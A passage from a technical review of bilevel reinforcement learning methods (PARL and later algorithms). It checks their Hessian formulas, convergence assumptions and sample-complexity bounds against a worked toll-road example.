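The toll example shows the size of the error. Suppose the driver's objective has no entropy term, the toll is zero and p = 0.731. The reward is 1 on the fast road and 0 on the ring road, so V is p, and its second derivative in θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = −0.091. The printed formula instead multiplies the probability of the fast road by the second derivative of log p, which gives 0.731 × (−0.197) = −0.144. The missing term is 0.731 × 0.269² = 0.053, and adding it gives the correct value of −0.091.

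The printed formula also depends on something that cannot matter. Adding the same amount to the reward on both roads gives the driver no reason to change, and it leaves the true second derivative as it was. The printed formula gives a different value each time:

| Reward on the fast road | Reward on the ring road | Printed formula | Direct differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.144 | −0.091 |
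| 2 | 1 | −0.340 | −0.091 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.053 | −0.091 |

With the outer product included, the added amount has no effect, because S Sᵀ + ∇S averages to zero. The two printed versions can also differ when a task has more than one step, because the 2023 formula pairs each reward with every action in the trajectory, while the 2024 formula pairs it only with the actions taken up to that point. Either would be correct with the missing term restored.

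How far the error would mislead a principal depends on how the principal uses the formula. To apply it to the regularised toll, the city has to decide where to put the entropy term. One choice is to count it as part of the reward, replacing r with r − log π. At a toll of zero, the printed formula then gives a Hessian of −0.258 instead of −0.197, an estimated response of −0.76 instead of −1, and a gradient of G of 0.150 instead of 0.197. The gradient still points in a usable direction. At higher tolls, however, the formula overstates the response, with an estimate of about −3.2 at a toll of 2. A city that followed it would keep raising the toll to about 10, where almost nobody uses the fast road and G is −5.0, much worse than the −0.73 with no toll.

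In an appendix to the 2024 version, Chakraborty and colleagues also use the formula to argue that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues under a softmax policy, provided that the features describing states and actions are sufficiently varied. The toll without entropy is a counterexample. When the driver is equally likely to take either road, the printed formula gives −0.125, but the true second derivative is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse there. Their bound on how fast the Hessian changes also comes from the printed formula, but it looks easy to repair because their assumptions already limit the size and the rate of change of S.

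### The cost of second derivatives

A policy with d parameters has a Hessian with d² entries, and standard methods for inverting it take time proportional to d³. Chakraborty and colleagues list networks with 1,024 units in each hidden layer for some of their simulated robots. About a million weights connect two such layers, and the Hessian for those weights alone would have about 1.1 trillion entries and fill 4.4 terabytes at four bytes each. For their other robots, they list 256 units per layer, and the corresponding Hessian would fill 17 gigabytes.

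The principal can compute the response term, −V_νθ (V_θθ)⁻¹ g, without inverting the Hessian V_θθ, by solving V_θθ x = g for the vector x and multiplying x by −V_νθ. Iterative methods can approximate x from products of the Hessian with a vector, which saves memory because the whole matrix is never stored. The principal must still differentiate the agent's value function twice, and each iteration adds computation to each reward step. In a comparison of six algorithms, the slides for *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* list PARL as the only one that needs second derivatives.

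Sampling noise can bias the estimated response even when the Hessian estimate is unbiased, because the response depends on the Hessian's inverse. Suppose the true Hessian is −0.2 and two equally likely estimates of it are −0.1 and −0.3. The estimates average −0.2, but their inverses, −10 and −3.3, average −6.7 instead of the correct −5.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that their experiments used TorchOpt, a software library, to evaluate the gradient through the agent's learning, along with first-order approximations to make the computation more manageable. The agent was trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm with an entropy bonus, rather than the plain policy-gradient steps in the pseudocode. Because they used a library, it is unclear whether the missing Hessian term affected the results. Software will reproduce the printed formula if it differentiates the return times log π twice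 on trajectories it treats as fixed, but other ways of setting up the calculation will not.

A first-order approximation can get the direction right and still lead to the wrong reward. One simple approximation replaces the Hessian with minus the identity matrix, so no matrix has to be inverted. In the toll example, it gives a response of −0.197 at a toll of zero, when the true response is −1. The city therefore underestimates the benefit of raising the toll relative to the running cost. It still raises the toll, but stops at about 0.57, where G is −0.62, compared with −0.47 at the best toll.

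## What the convergence theorem proves

A-PARL adjusts the reward using an agent that has taken only K training steps, so the gradient it follows is slightly wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, these errors shrink fast enough for the true gradient of G to approach zero. They had already stated the same theorem in the 2023 workshop paper, with almost the same assumptions and proof.

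### The theorem and its assumptions

For a principal that maximises G, Theorem 1 is

(1/T) Σₜ ‖∇νG(νₜ, θ*(νₜ))‖² ≤ (G* − G₀)/(δ₁T) + ηδ₂LZ/(δ₁μ(1 − η)T).

The left side is the average squared gradient over T reward updates. On the right, G₀ is the starting value of G and G* is its highest possible value. Z is the largest squared distance between the agent's starting parameters and any best response, L is the fastest rate at which the agent's policy gradient can change, and μ is the PL constant. Each policy step multiplies the agent's shortfall in value by at most η, which is below 1. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ depend on the size of the reward steps. Only T varies on the right, so the average falls at least as fast as 1/T.

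In the toll example with exact best responses, the squared gradients at the city's first four tolls (0, 0.98, 1.74 and 1.96) are 0.039, 0.023, 0.002 and almost zero, so their average is 0.016. After forty updates the average would be about 0.0016, although the toll would have stopped changing long before. The theorem's rate is a worst case, so an easy problem can converge much faster.

The four assumptions are:

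1. The principal's gradient changes smoothly with the agent's policy: ‖∇νG(ν, θ) − ∇νG(ν, θ′)‖ ≤ L_g ‖θ − θ′‖.
2. No reward is larger than R in size, and changing the reward parameters from ν to ν′ changes each reward by at most L_r ‖ν − ν′‖.
3. The policy π, the gradient ∇θ log π and the second derivative ∇²θ log π all change smoothly with θ, in the same sense as in the first assumption, and ‖∇θ log π‖ never exceeds a constant B.
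4. The agent's value V satisfies the PL condition in θ and has a unique optimum. Every eigenvalue of its Hessian V_θθ lies between −l̂ and −μ̂ or between μ̂ and l̂, so none is close to zero.

The third assumption is mild for softmax policies. If the policy scores each action by a weighted sum of features, and the feature vectors have length at most ζ, then ∇θ log π has length at most 2ζ.

The proof also relies on an unlisted assumption, that ∇νG changes smoothly with ν, to predict how much a reward step raises G. The first listed assumption covers only changes in θ. For example, suppose the toll cost 0.05ν⁴ per journey to run. The first assumption does not limit this cost, because the cost does not depend on θ. But the cost rises so steeply that, with any fixed step size, the city would overshoot by more and more if it started from a high enough toll. Assuming smoothness in ν as well would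 fix this.

### From the agent's error to the principal's

The proof begins with the agent. Under the PL condition, K policy steps reduce the agent's shortfall in value to at most η^K times what it was. Chakraborty and colleagues then convert this shortfall into a distance between policy parameters. The PL condition with a unique optimum implies quadratic growth, meaning that the shortfall is at least (μ/2)‖θ − θ*‖², so a policy with a small shortfall must have parameters close to θ*. The result is

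‖θᴷ − θ*‖² ≤ η^K LZ/μ.

The second step bounds how much the trajectories of the partly trained agent differ from those of its best response. The proof uses a hybrid agent that chooses its first action with the partly trained policy and all later actions with the best response. Replacing one action at a time in this way turns one policy into the other. Each replacement adds at most the largest difference between the two policies in any state, so the total difference grows at most in proportion to the length of the trajectory.

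The toll example has only one action to replace. A driver who has trained to log-odds of 0.9 instead of 1 takes the fast road on 71.1 percent of journeys instead of 73.1 percent. The difference of 0.020 is within the bound of 0.025, a quarter of the error in the log-odds.

The third step bounds the error in the principal's gradient. Part of the error comes from averaging over the wrong trajectories. The rest comes from the formula inside the average, because the principal evaluates the Hessian, the mixed derivative and ∇θ log π at θᴷ instead of θ*. Chakraborty and colleagues present the first part as the novelty of their analysis. Both parts shrink as θᴷ approaches θ*, so

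‖estimated gradient − true gradient‖² ≤ C ‖θᴷ − θ*‖².

The constant C can be large. One of its terms grows with the fourth power of the length of the principal's trajectories, so doubling the length multiplies that term by 16.

The last step is a standard argument for gradient methods. If the reward step is small enough, each update satisfies

G(νₜ₊₁) ≥ G(νₜ) + δ₁ ‖∇νG(νₜ)‖² − δ₂ ‖θᴷ − θ*‖²,

where νₜ₊₁ and νₜ stand for the rewards together with the agent's best responses to them. When the proof adds these inequalities over T updates, all the intermediate values of G cancel. The total gain in G cannot exceed G* − G₀, so the squared gradients can add up to only a limited amount unless the agent's errors are large. The proof lets K grow by one in each round, from 1 to T. The errors are then proportional to η, η², η³ and so on, whose sum never exceeds η/(1 − η). Dividing by T gives the theorem.

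Some of the printed constants need correcting. The theorem's δ₂ omits C, although the proof in the appendix includes it. The bound on the first part of the gradient error should multiply the difference between trajectories by the size of the quantity being averaged, but it omits this factor, so the bound would stay the same if the principal doubled U. Neither mistake changes the rate in T.

### What 1/T counts

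The theorem bounds the average squared gradient in terms of the number of reward updates. Ten times as many updates make this bound ten times smaller, but they make the corresponding bound on the gradient's typical size only about three times smaller.

Also, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient over all updates, whereas the algorithm returns the last reward. If the proof is right, the gradient at the last reward tends to zero as T grows, because the sum of the squared gradients stays finite, but the theorem gives no rate. A simple remedy is to return a reward chosen at random from those tried, since its expected squared gradient is exactly the average in the theorem. The algorithm in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) does this.

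Neither the theorem nor the pseudocode mentions that K has to grow. The choice K = t + 1, where t numbers the rounds from zero, appears only in the proof, although the text notes that K depends on t in the analysis. If K stays fixed, every round contributes an error of the same size, and the second term of the bound becomes

δ₂LZη^K/(δ₁μ),

which does not shrink however many times the principal updates the reward.

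A fixed K can lead to the wrong toll. Suppose the driver starts every round by choosing either road with equal probability and takes one policy step of size 1. If the city moves the toll in small steps, the toll settles at 2.17 instead of 1.98, and the true gradient of G at 2.17 is −0.036. With five policy steps per round, the toll settles at 2.00. The error arises because the driver restarts from the same policy every round. If the driver continued from the previous round's policy instead, that policy would adapt to a slowly changing toll, and even one step per round would lead to the right toll. The proof does not use this, because Z measures the distance from the same starting policy in every round.

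When K grows with t, the agent takes T(T + 1)/2 policy steps over T updates, which is 5,050 for a hundred updates and 500,500 for a thousand. A principal that knows T in advance can avoid this growth by using about log T / log(1/η) policy steps in every round, which makes η^K about 1/T and keeps the overall rate. For a thousand updates with η = 0.9, this comes to 66 policy steps per round and 66,000 in total.

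Chakraborty and colleagues call 1/T a sample complexity bound in their abstract and describe T in the introduction as the number of episodes. Sample complexity is the amount of data a method needs, measured here in trajectories or single environment steps. With ten trajectories per policy step, a hundred reward updates would use 50,500 trajectories for the agent's training alone.

The theorem doesn't establish how many samples PARL needs, because the analysis assumes exact gradients, Hessians and mixed derivatives. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that standard techniques would extend it to estimates from samples. Gaur and colleagues list no sample complexity for PARL in their table of results for bilevel reinforcement learning. The number of samples can differ greatly from the number of iterations. To reach accuracy ε, the method in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with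 Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε and roughly 1/ε² samples.

### Why the fourth assumption cannot hold everywhere

Chakraborty and colleagues say that their rate matches Ghadimi and Wang's without requiring strong convexity at the lower level. When the agent maximises, the corresponding property is strong concavity, meaning that V curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

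The fourth assumption restores this property. The eigenvalues of the Hessian measure how V curves in different directions, and by the third assumption they change continuously with θ. At the agent's optimum they are all negative, because V cannot curve upwards at a maximum and the fourth assumption excludes zero. As θ moves away from the optimum, no eigenvalue can become positive without passing through the excluded values around zero. All of them therefore stay at or below −μ̂, so V is strongly concave. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) correctly lists strong convexity among PARL's requirements, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe V as non-convex.

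Strong concavity also conflicts with the second assumption if θ may take any value. A strongly concave V falls without limit as θ moves away from the optimum, but V can never fall below −HR if rewards are at most R in absolute value and the task has H steps. Dropping the condition on eigenvalues would not remove the conflict, because the PL condition with a unique optimum implies quadratic growth, which is also unbounded.

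Even the regularised toll example violates the assumption. With no toll and an entropy weight of 1, the driver's best log-odds are 1, and V curves downwards there. The second derivative is zero at log-odds of about −1.06, where the driver takes the fast road on 26 percent of journeys. A driver who starts below this point has to cross it during training. If training stops close to it, the principal divides by a number close to zero and greatly overestimates the driver's response.

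The natural repair is to make the assumption only for policies near the best response. The proof would then have to show that the agent's policy stays near the best response while both the policy and the reward change, which Chakraborty and colleagues do not show. Their Z can also be infinite. In the toll example, it is infinite unless the city limits the toll, because the best log-odds, 1 − ν, fall without limit as the toll rises.

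### Softmax policies

According to Chakraborty and colleagues, a unique best response requires a tabular or softmax policy, but a softmax policy does not ensure uniqueness. The driver has no finite optimum without an entropy term, and with one parameter per action, many values of θ give the same policy. The derivative of the action probabilities with respect to θ shows this redundancy. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, by Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), gives this derivative as the matrix diag(π) − ππᵀ, which has no inverse because each of its rows sums to zero.

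Chakraborty and colleagues cite Lemma 8 of the same paper as evidence that softmax policies satisfy the PL condition. For a problem with one state and a single best action a*, Mei and colleagues prove the inequality

‖∇V(θ)‖ ≥ π(a*) · (V* − V(θ)).

They call it non-uniform because the factor π(a*) depends on the current policy, whereas the PL condition needs one constant for all policies. They also show by example that no fixed constant can replace this factor. Suppose three actions give rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½. When ε is 0.001, the policy's value is 0.998 below the best value, but its gradient has length less than 0.003. A gradient method would barely change the policy, although the agent chooses the best action only once in 500 attempts.

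Lemma 8 extends the inequality to MDPs with several states. The extended inequality cannot be uniform either, because a one-state problem is also an MDP.

The inequality is also weaker than the PL condition near the optimum, where π(a*) is close to 1. It compares the shortfall in value with the length of the gradient, while the PL condition compares the shortfall with the squared length. For the driver without a toll or an entropy term, V = p, so the gradient is p(1 − p) and the shortfall is 1 − p. The PL condition then requires μ to be at most ½p²(1 − p). This bound is about 0.005 when p is 0.99 and 0.0005 when p is 0.999, and it approaches 0 as p approaches 1, so no positive μ works for every p.

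As a result, the agent's shortfall shrinks more slowly than the geometric rate that the first step of the convergence proof requires. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps and no faster. For example, a driver who is equally likely to choose either road at first and learns with a step size of 1 still chooses the worse road on about 1 percent of journeys after 100 steps and 0.1 percent after 1,000.

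Chakraborty and colleagues argue in their appendix that varied features rule out zero eigenvalues. Besides leaving out the Hessian term, this argument uses the wrong matrix. It requires φφᵀ to have no zero eigenvalues, where φ(s, a) is the vector of features that the policy uses to score an action. But their formula contains the covariance of the features across the policy's actions, which is the average of φφᵀ minus a product of average features.

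The covariance can be singular when the average of φφᵀ is not. Suppose the driver's policy has two features, one equal to 1 on both roads and the other equal to 1 only on the fast road. The average of φφᵀ is invertible whenever the driver sometimes takes each road. But the first feature is the same on both roads, so it has no variance and the covariance matrix is singular. Without that feature, the remaining variance is p(1 − p), which still approaches zero as the driver settles on one road. Good features therefore cannot keep the eigenvalues away from zero while the agent approaches a deterministic policy.

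### How far regularisation helps

Entropy regularisation keeps the driver's best policy from becoming deterministic, so the second derivative there is negative. Mei and colleagues prove that regularised softmax policy gradient converges geometrically in the tabular case with exact gradients. With an entropy weight of 1 and no toll, each policy step of size 1 removes about a fifth of the driver's remaining error near the optimum. However, regularisation does not remove redundant parameters.

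Geometric convergence from a given start does not imply that a single PL constant holds for all starts. For example, a regularised driver with log-odds of −10 is 1.31 below the best value, but the gradient there is only 0.0005. In Mei and colleagues' analysis, the factor by which the error shrinks depends on the current policy. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) also obtains a non-uniform coefficient for a broader family of regularised policies.

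Lowering the entropy weight from 1 to 0.1 also brings the driver's choices closer to those of a driver who simply maximises reward, but it slows convergence. The best log-odds without a toll rise from 1 to 10, and the second derivative at the optimum shrinks in size from 0.197 to 0.0000045. With policy steps of size 1, halving the remaining error near the optimum then takes about 150,000 steps instead of about 3.

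Another problem is that an agent with a larger policy can get stuck short of the optimum. Gaur and colleagues construct a smooth policy that gives every action a positive probability and still has a stationary point short of its optimum, even though the value function can be represented exactly. Smoothness and randomness alone therefore do not prevent the agent from getting stuck. A proof for neural networks needs assumptions about the particular network and where training starts.

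Gaur and colleagues give such a proof for a specially constructed network. They penalize moving away from a fixed reference policy and start training from that policy. They also require the derivatives of the network's action scores to vary enough between actions at the start, as measured by a covariance matrix like the one in PARL's appendix. That covariance vanishes as the policy becomes deterministic, but the condition applies only to the starting policy, which is random. A strong enough penalty then gives the agent's objective the required curvature in a region around the start, and they prove that training stays in that region with high probability. The agent finds the best policy within the region, which may not be the best one overall.

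These results suggest that a theorem like PARL's could hold for a regularised agent that stays close to a suitable starting policy. The principal would then optimise G for that agent's behaviour.

### What a stationary point means for alignment

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the limit of their algorithm as a local Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. At this point, the agent has reached its best response and no small change in the reward would raise G at a first-order rate. They also claim, in the conclusion of the workshop version, that convergence to the principal's broader goals is guaranteed, but the theorem does not support this.

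A change to the toll example shows why. Suppose the fast road is worth 6 to the driver, each fast trip costs the residents 8, and the toll costs 0.02ν² to run. A fast trip still has a net cost of 2. G now has three stationary points:

| Toll ν | Share of journeys on the fast road | G | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 99.7% | −1.99 | local maximum |
| 3.5 | 92% | −2.09 | local minimum |
| 7.5 | 18% | −1.49 | global maximum |

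A city that starts without a toll and adjusts it in small steps stops at a toll of 0.14. The driver values the fast road so highly that a small toll changes almost nothing, while the cost of running the toll rises. The city would have to raise the toll past 3.5, making things worse along the way, before further increases began to help.

A small gradient is also weak evidence that the principal has improved anything. In this example the gradient is 0.005 before the city charges any toll, so a city that stopped when the gradient fell below 0.01 would never charge one. G is nearly flat at zero toll because the driver hardly responds to the toll, even though nearly every journey harms the residents.

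The theorem also holds whether or not U is a good measure of what matters. The private road company, which ignores the residents, reaches a stationary point at its own best toll, and by the theorem's standard this is as successful as the city's result. Because G is an average over trajectories, a policy at a stationary point may still cause disasters that are too rare, or count for too little in U, to affect the average much.

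The theorem also allows G to fall during learning. Each reward update can lower G by an amount that depends on the agent's error, which is likely to be largest in the early rounds, when K is small. In the original toll example, suppose the driver starts with log-odds of −1.5, there is no toll and both step sizes are 1. In the first round the proof's schedule allows one policy step, which leaves the driver close to the point where the second derivative is zero. The city then estimates the gradient of G as about −2.1, although the true value is 0.197, and sets a toll of −2.1, which pays drivers to use the residential road. A driver who learned the best response to this payment would take that road on 96 percent of journeys.

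## Later algorithms and their guarantees

PARL requires the agent's Hessian to be invertible everywhere, a condition that even the regularised toll example does not satisfy. Later algorithms use only first derivatives. They obtain the agent's response from the formula for an entropy-regularised policy, from a penalty on the agent's shortfall in value, or from a record of its training.

### Using the softmax formula

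Write Q*(s, a) for the action values in the softmax formula for an entropy-regularised agent, and V*(s) for the best value attainable from state s, both with the entropy bonus included. The formula then becomes

π*(a | s) = exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / κ ),

and taking logarithms and differentiating gives

∇ν log π*(a | s) = ( ∇νQ*(s, a) − ∇νV*(s) ) / κ.

The left side is the quantity that PARL computes with an inverted Hessian. Yang, Gao and Yuan show in *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* that the principal can estimate the right side by running the agent's policy, because

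∇νV*(s) = E[ Σₕ γʰ ∇νr_ν(sₕ, aₕ) ],

where the trajectory starts in s and follows π*. The formula for ∇νQ*(s, a) is the same except that the first action is a. The agent does change its policy when the reward changes, but near an optimum a small change of policy has no first-order effect on value, so only the change in the reward itself remains.

If ν is a toll, ∇νV*(s) is minus the expected discounted number of tolls the driver will pay from s onwards. A higher toll therefore makes the driver more likely to choose an action that leads to fewer expected discounted tolls than their average choice in that state. A free road that ends at a toll bridge still counts as one toll, discounted for the delay.

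In the one-step toll example, when the toll is zero and κ = 1, the fast road incurs the toll once and the average choice incurs it 0.731 times. The log-probability of the fast road therefore changes at a rate of −1 + 0.731 = −0.269 per unit of toll. Multiplying this rate by the city's score of −1 and by the probability of a fast trip, 0.731, gives 0.197, the same response term as before.

The method does not need the agent's problem to be concave. V* solves the equation

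V(s) = κ log Σₐ exp( (r_ν(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)) / κ ),

and changing V by at most 1 in every state changes the right side by at most γ. Since γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. Its derivative comes from a linear system with one equation per state, which always has a unique solution. Yang and colleagues can therefore prove the properties of the best response that Chakraborty and colleagues had to assume.

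They do so for a finite number of states and actions, with a policy that can assign any probabilities to the actions in each state. A neural network may not be able to represent π* exactly, in which case the formula is only an approximation. Thoma and colleagues credit the derivative of the softmax policy to the 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues, but that paper's convergence result assumed that the principal's whole problem was convex in the reward parameters.

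Yang and colleagues give three algorithms. M-SoBiRL is for a principal who knows the transition probabilities. After each reward step, the algorithm applies a fixed number of updates to a table of estimated Q-values, starting from the previous round's table. It also takes a single gradient step on the linear system instead of solving it again. The average squared gradient still falls as 1/T, whereas PARL's proof needs more policy steps in every round. Reusing old estimates works because a small reward step changes the best response only a little. M-SoBiRL is close to a single-loop method, in which both levels are updated together.

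SoBiRL does not need the transition probabilities. In each round, the agent trains until its policy is within a chosen accuracy of the best response, which takes a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The principal then updates the reward using expected reward gradients under that policy. This algorithm also needs about 1/ε reward updates to bring the average squared gradient down to order ε, but the analysis assumes that the expectations are computed exactly.

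The stochastic version, Stoc-SoBiRL, estimates these expectations from samples and uses momentum, which combines new gradient estimates with old ones to reduce noise. It needs about 1/ε^1.5 reward updates and 1/ε^3.5 samples. For ε = 0.01, with all constants set to 1, that means 1,000 updates with 10,000 samples each. The sample count covers the principal's samples but not the agent's training. The principal also needs a simulator that can start from any state and action.

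These rates do not show how much a small κ limits the step size. As κ falls from 1 to 0.1, the driver switches between roads more abruptly, and the maximum curvature of the city's objective rises from about 0.2 to about 10. The largest safe step size then falls by a factor of about fifty.

### Learning from trajectories when agents differ

A government that sets taxes cannot inspect a household's learning algorithm, and it faces many households with different preferences. Thoma and colleagues' Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD) addresses both difficulties. Each agent's MDP depends partly on a random context ξ that the principal does not control. The context can represent the agent's preferences or outside conditions such as the weather. The principal maximises its average result over contexts.

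Designing for an average agent can give a very different answer. Suppose half the drivers value the fast road at 0 and half at 4, while each fast trip still costs the residents 2. The average driver values the fast road at 2, so a city that designs for this driver sees no net harm and charges nothing. But each fast trip creates a net loss of 2 if the driver is in the first group and a net gain of 2 if the driver is in the second. The best toll, about 1.22, deters mostly the first group and raises average welfare from 0.48 to 0.64 per journey.

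HPGD draws one context per round and lets the agent train. It then uses observed trajectories from the resulting policy to estimate the same difference, ∇νQ* − ∇νV*, and takes one step on the reward parameters. To estimate an infinite discounted sum from a finite trajectory, it ends the trajectory after each step with probability 1 − γ. The trajectory reaches step h with probability γʰ, so the undiscounted sum over the trajectory has the same expected value as the infinite discounted sum. With γ = 0.9, the average length is ten steps.

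The agent can use any learning algorithm, provided that the expected squared error of its policy is at most δ². Thoma and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient at a randomly chosen round is of order

1/(αT) + δ + α,

where α is the step size and T the number of rounds. The last term comes from sampling noise and does not shrink with more rounds unless the steps get smaller. With α and δ both proportional to 1/√T, the bound falls as 1/√T, so reaching ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. With exact gradients the noise term vanishes and about 1/ε rounds are enough.

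Besides trajectories, the principal needs to know how its parameters change the agent's reward. If the parameters also affect the environment, the principal needs to know how they change the transition probabilities, as well as the agent's value function.

If the principal controls only a toll or a bonus, it can manage with less. The private road company's gradient is

p − νp(1 − p)/κ − 0.1ν,

and the company can read p from its own records. It need not know how much the driver values the fast road, because raising the toll by 1 lowers the reward for a fast trip by 1 whatever the trip is worth. HPGD thus recovers part of the hidden information that the basic model leaves out.

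The company still has to know κ, which measures how randomly drivers choose. If the true κ is 0.5 and the company assumes 1, it underestimates by half how strongly drivers respond. It settles at a toll of 1.19 and earns 0.41 per journey, while the best toll, 0.91, earns 0.45.

The agent's training can take most of the total computation. Under the theorem's settings, δ is of order ε, and an agent that uses soft Q-learning (which learns Q* from sampled transitions) needs about 1/ε² steps in every round, or 1/ε⁴ in all. A principal who controls the training can avoid most of these steps by stopping at a random time. Suppose the k-th checkpoint comes after k·2ᵏ steps. The gradient estimate at the last checkpoint equals the estimate at the first plus all the changes between successive checkpoints. The algorithm computes only one of these changes, chosen at random, divides it by the probability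 of choosing it, and adds it to the first estimate, so the result equals the last checkpoint's estimate on average.

Later changes take more computation, and the algorithm chooses them less often. With ten checkpoints and constants set to 1, training to the end takes 10,240 steps, while the randomised version takes about 108 on average. The randomised estimate is noisier, but its variance grows only in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

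### Replacing optimality by a penalty

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, turn the two levels into one. The principal chooses the reward parameters and a policy together, as if it could dictate the agent's behaviour, but pays a penalty when the policy is not the agent's best. With the principal as maximiser, the new objective is

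G(ν, θ) − λ [ V*(ν) − V(ν, θ) ],

where V*(ν) is the agent's best attainable value and λ > 0 is the penalty weight. The bracket is the agent's shortfall, and it is zero only at a best response.

If G varies by at most C, the shortfall is at most C/λ. The original problem's best solution has no shortfall, so it has no penalty. The best solution of the penalised problem must score at least as well, so its penalty, λ times the shortfall, cannot exceed its gain in G, which is at most C. A principal who wants a shortfall of at most δ can therefore choose λ = C/δ. If the optimiser stops within ε of the best penalised score, the bound grows by ε/λ.

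In the toll example, the penalised solution assumes a driver whose log-odds are 1/λ lower than they would really be:

| Penalty weight λ | Toll | Assumed share on the fast road | Actual share | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 | 14.9% | 32.3% | 0.079 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 25.8% | 27.7% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 0.00001 |

With λ = 1, the city expects half as many fast trips as actually occur. Its toll is still close to the best one, 1.98, but its forecast of welfare is badly wrong. The policy in the penalised solution serves only to find the reward, so the principal should judge that reward by how an agent trained on it behaves.

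The shortfall here shrinks by a factor of about 100 for each tenfold increase in λ, faster than C/λ. Shen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a second penalty, the Bellman penalty. It measures how much the agent loses by its choice in each state if it acts optimally afterwards. With entropy regularisation, λ only needs to grow as 1/√δ. The two penalties are the same in a one-step problem such as the toll.

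The PBRL algorithm first trains a separate policy that is nearly optimal for the agent. It then uses that policy to estimate the gradient of the penalty and updates ν and θ together. In the toll example, the penalty adds λ(p* − p) to the gradient in ν, where p* is the true share of fast trips and p is the assumed share. This term plays the role of the response term. At the solution with λ = 10, it is 10 × (0.277 − 0.258), or about 0.196, which balances the marginal running cost.

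Shen and colleagues tested the method on ten randomly generated games, each with 100 states and five actions per player. The leader earned more with either penalty than when both players followed the gradients of their own payoffs, and it earned the most with the value penalty.

A large λ improves accuracy but slows the algorithm, because the step size must shrink in proportion to 1/λ. Shen and colleagues give a bound of λ/ε reward updates, up to logarithmic factors. They treat the initial penalised objective as a constant, which is reasonable only if the first policy is already close to a best response. Otherwise the initial penalty is proportional to λ, and the bound grows as λ²/ε.

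The convergence theorem also concerns the gradient of the penalised objective, not that of G itself. Shen and colleagues show that local and global optima of the penalised problem are also optima of a version of the original problem that allows a small shortfall, but an algorithm may stop at a stationary point that is not even a local optimum.

When the agent has several best responses, the penalised problem still makes sense, but it assumes that the agent picks the one that suits the principal best. This is risky if the agent has no reason to do so. The convergence theorem requires entropy regularisation, which rules out multiple best responses.

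Shen and colleagues also extend the method to two agents in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. The principal now needs a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, instead of a single agent's best response. The penalty is λ times the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change, so if one could gain 0.3 and the other 0.2, the penalty is 0.5λ. The rate is the same, but the analysis does not cover agents who can gain by cooperating.

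### How many samples the penalty method needs

PBRL's theorem bounds the number of updates for a finite set of states. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, count samples and allow continuous states and actions. They use the same penalty, with σ = 1/λ, and train two policies in each round. One maximises the agent's value V, and the other maximises V + σG, so it leans slightly towards the principal. If θ* and θ_σ are the resulting parameters, the gradient for the reward update is

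∇νG(ν, θ_σ) + ( ∇νV(ν, θ_σ) − ∇νV(ν, θ*) ) / σ,

where ∇ν acts on the first argument only.

The second term replaces the Hessian with a finite difference. With no toll and σ = 0.1, the two policies use the fast road on 71.1 and 73.1 percent of journeys. Dividing the difference between these shares by σ gives 0.201, close to the true response term of 0.197. With σ = 0.01, the estimate would be within 0.001 of the truth if the city knew both shares exactly.

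A smaller σ requires more samples for the same precision. If the city estimates each share from 10,000 journeys, the standard error of the result is about 0.06 with σ = 0.1. With σ = 0.01 it is about 0.6, which is three times the quantity the city wants to measure.

The same trade-off produces the ε⁻³ bound, where ε is the target for the average squared gradient of G. The penalty introduces an error of order σ², so σ² has to be about ε. Sampling adds an error of order 1/(σ²n), where n is the number of samples per reward update, so n has to be about 1/ε². There are about 1/ε reward updates, so the total is about 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the count for Stoc-SoBiRL, this total includes the agent's training. The agent estimates its Q-values with a neural network, and any error the network cannot remove stays in the bound however many samples the principal uses.

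Gaur and colleagues avoid computing second derivatives, but they still assume that the second derivatives of both policies' objectives change smoothly. They also assume that both objectives satisfy the PL condition and that the principal's own gradient estimates are unbiased. Their printed inequality for the PL condition is reversed. It bounds the squared gradient from above, which smoothness already does, but the proof needs a bound from below.

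They also keep the policy parameters in a bounded set and give every action at least a fixed minimum probability. This removes some counterexamples to PARL's assumptions, because a driver who can never become almost certain to take one road stays away from the flattest parts of the objective. However, the resulting constant μ may be tiny. If there is no toll and the regularised driver's log-odds must lie between −5 and 5, μ can be at most about 0.0006.

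Later papers by overlapping groups of authors lower the sample count. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) analyze first-order methods and show that about ε⁻² samples are enough to bring the expected squared gradient to order ε. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* gives the same count, but three approximation errors remain in its bound.

Improving these rates much further would require extra structure. Thoma and colleagues point out that HPGD's rate of 1/ε² matches a lower bound for minimising smooth, non-convex functions with noisy gradients, so no method that uses only such gradients can guarantee a better rate in the worst case. Stoc-SoBiRL's 1/ε^1.5 updates do not contradict this bound because each update averages many samples. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal also cite a 2026 paper on lower bounds for bilevel problems, but it assumes a strongly convex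 lower level, which reinforcement learning generally lacks.

### Constraints and the agent's actual training

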